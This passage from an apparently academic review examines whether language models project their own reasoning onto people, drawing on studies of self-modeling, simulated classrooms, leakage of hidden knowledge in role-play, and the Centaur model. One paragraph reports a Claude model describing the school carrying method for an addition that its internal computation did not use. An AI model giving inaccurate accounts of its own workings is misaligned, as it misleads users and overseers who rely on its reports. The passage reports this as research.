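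The models departed from people in the same direction when they simulated a person's choice and when they predicted one. That is consistent with projection, but Ryan Liu and colleagues found a reason to think that the models learned the error from people. People also assume that others choose rationally when they interpret what others do, and the models' interpretations agreed closely with theirs. Writers who assume this will explain a friend's decision by the reasons that favoured it, and a model trained on many such explanations could learn the assumption without relying on how it makes its own choices. To show projection, researchers would have to train a model to take worse gambles and find that it then expected worse gambles from people.

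### Whether there is a self-model to reason from

Humphrey thought that people understand others by first observing themselves. A language model that worked this way would need a self-model, an internal representation of its own states and how it makes decisions. It would also need to be at least as good at describing itself as at describing others. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested both abilities with a text game.

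The player is in a room with a teammate and one or two opponents. The characters put objects into containers, move them, and walk in and out of the room, and they can't see what happens while they are outside. At the end, one character has to say what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the player can ask or tell somebody what a container holds, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. If the teammate has to answer and missed the last change, the player should tell her. If the player has to answer and left the room while others stayed, the contents may have changed, so the player should ask a teammate who stayed.

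Ackerman gave 26 such scenarios to 28 models released since May 2024 and to 10 people, who did well on all the tasks. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models matched people in tracking what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognising that it might be ignorant. Scores on the self-knowledge task did not correlate with scores on any other task, or with how capable or recent a model was.

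Follow-up tests suggest the models understood the game. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew, the average score on the self-knowledge task rose from 53% to 92%. When he kept the story and asked the models what each character knew, they were right about the teammate's knowledge 95% of the time and about their own 62% of the time. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on everything.

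These models seem to have learned to track what others know without first learning to track what they know themselves. The models that were worst at judging their own ignorance were not also the worst at judging a teammate's, although they should have been if they understood teammates by analogy with themselves. People may be unable to set aside what they know, but they can usually tell when they have missed something because they were absent.

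The result doesn't rule out projection, because a system can project without a self-model. The agents that Raileanu and colleagues built ran their own policy from another player's position but never represented that policy as theirs. A language model could likewise estimate how people will answer a question by working out how it would answer, without representing itself. Ackerman's game also tests only whether a model notices that it missed an event. It doesn't measure the model's preferences or how it makes decisions, which a projecting model would draw on in the supermarket story.

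*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) proposes to have models play the game of guessing two thirds of the average against humans, against other AI systems, and against AI systems like themselves. Comparing a model's guesses against humans and against other AI systems shows whether it expects people and machines to play differently. Comparing its guesses against other AI systems and against systems like itself shows whether it plays differently when its opponents resemble it. Such a difference could be a sign of a self-model, but the phrase "like yourself" might just prompt a model to play as cleverly as it can.

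### When a model describes itself as a person

Language models can also wrongly describe themselves as thinking like people. Their training text contains many first-person accounts of how people think and very few accounts of how language models work. When a user asks a model how it reached an answer, it can most easily draw on what a person would have said. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

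This is anthropomorphic projection with the model itself as the target. It can give users a false picture of how a model works, and probably of what it can do. A model that predicted it would fail the exam questions that students fail would be badly wrong about the medical exam, where more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions that students found hardest. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants made the same mistake about ChatGPT. A model's account of itself is therefore weak evidence against a user's view of it as humanlike, since both may come from the same human descriptions.

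### Giving models better evidence about people

Li and colleagues' models could not play weak students convincingly because they had too much knowledge. One possible remedy is to use models with less knowledge. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole classrooms using ten publicly available models and 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12.

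A model answered each question many times, each time as a different pupil. Of these simulated pupils, 25% were below the basic level, 35% were basic, 25% were proficient and 15% were advanced, and the prompts described each level in the assessment's own terms. The predicted success rate was the share of simulated pupils who got the question right. The best correlations with the real success rates were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. Giving the pupils varied names, spread across sexes and ethnic groups, improved the predictions. Models judged difficulty poorly when asked directly what percentage of pupils would succeed.

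The models that were weaker at mathematics generally simulated classrooms better. Gemma-3-27b, which answered 83% of the questions correctly itself, reached a correlation of 0.72 for grade 8, while Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 93% correctly, reached 0.62. But Llama-3-8b answered 81% correctly, about the same as the Gemma model, and its correlation was only 0.44. Something besides weakness must matter, perhaps whether a model's mistakes resemble children's mistakes.

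These simulations deliberately use projection, since they build the estimate from the model's own answers. They choose a predictor that gets wrong some of the questions the pupils get wrong, which raises the actual similarity, *c*, in the error formula but doesn't reduce the projection weight, *w*. The improvement over Li and colleagues' results may also come from other differences, such as the fuller descriptions of the pupils and the averaging of many answers. The assessment publishes its questions with their success rates, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But a model that remembered the rates should have done well when asked for them directly, and these models did not.

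When the target doesn't know a fact, withholding it from the model works better than asking the model to ignore it. Zhang compared several ways of keeping hidden facts out of a character's replies. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive reduced leakage by about 20 points, but it made the models hold back facts the character did know. Asking models to list what the character could perceive before answering cut leakage by almost two thirds on average, but some models put the hidden fact on the list. Written reasoning made little difference for most publicly available models.

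The reliable method was to decide outside the model what the character could perceive. A program replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Across four kinds of hidden event, this reduced the average leak from 61 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were supposed to know. This is quarantine in Goldman's sense, except that the program does it before the model sees the scene. It works only where somebody has a record of what the other person knows, as in a game, so it would not work in a conversation with a stranger.

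In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to improve a language model's knowledge of people in general by training it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than existing psychological models did.

Such training doesn't show whether the original model projected, and it may not stop the model from doing so. It brings the model's own choices closer to people's, so a model that still used itself as a guide would predict them correctly more often. This helps only to the extent that the recorded people resemble the ones the model has to predict, and data from volunteers choosing between gambles may not help much in predicting a weak student's algebra. A user who asks a general assistant which gamble to take wants a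 better choice than most people would make, but if she asks what her customers will choose, she wants a prediction that includes their mistakes. Training the assistant to choose as people do helps with the second question but makes its answer to the first worse, unless it can keep its own choices separate from its predictions of other people's.
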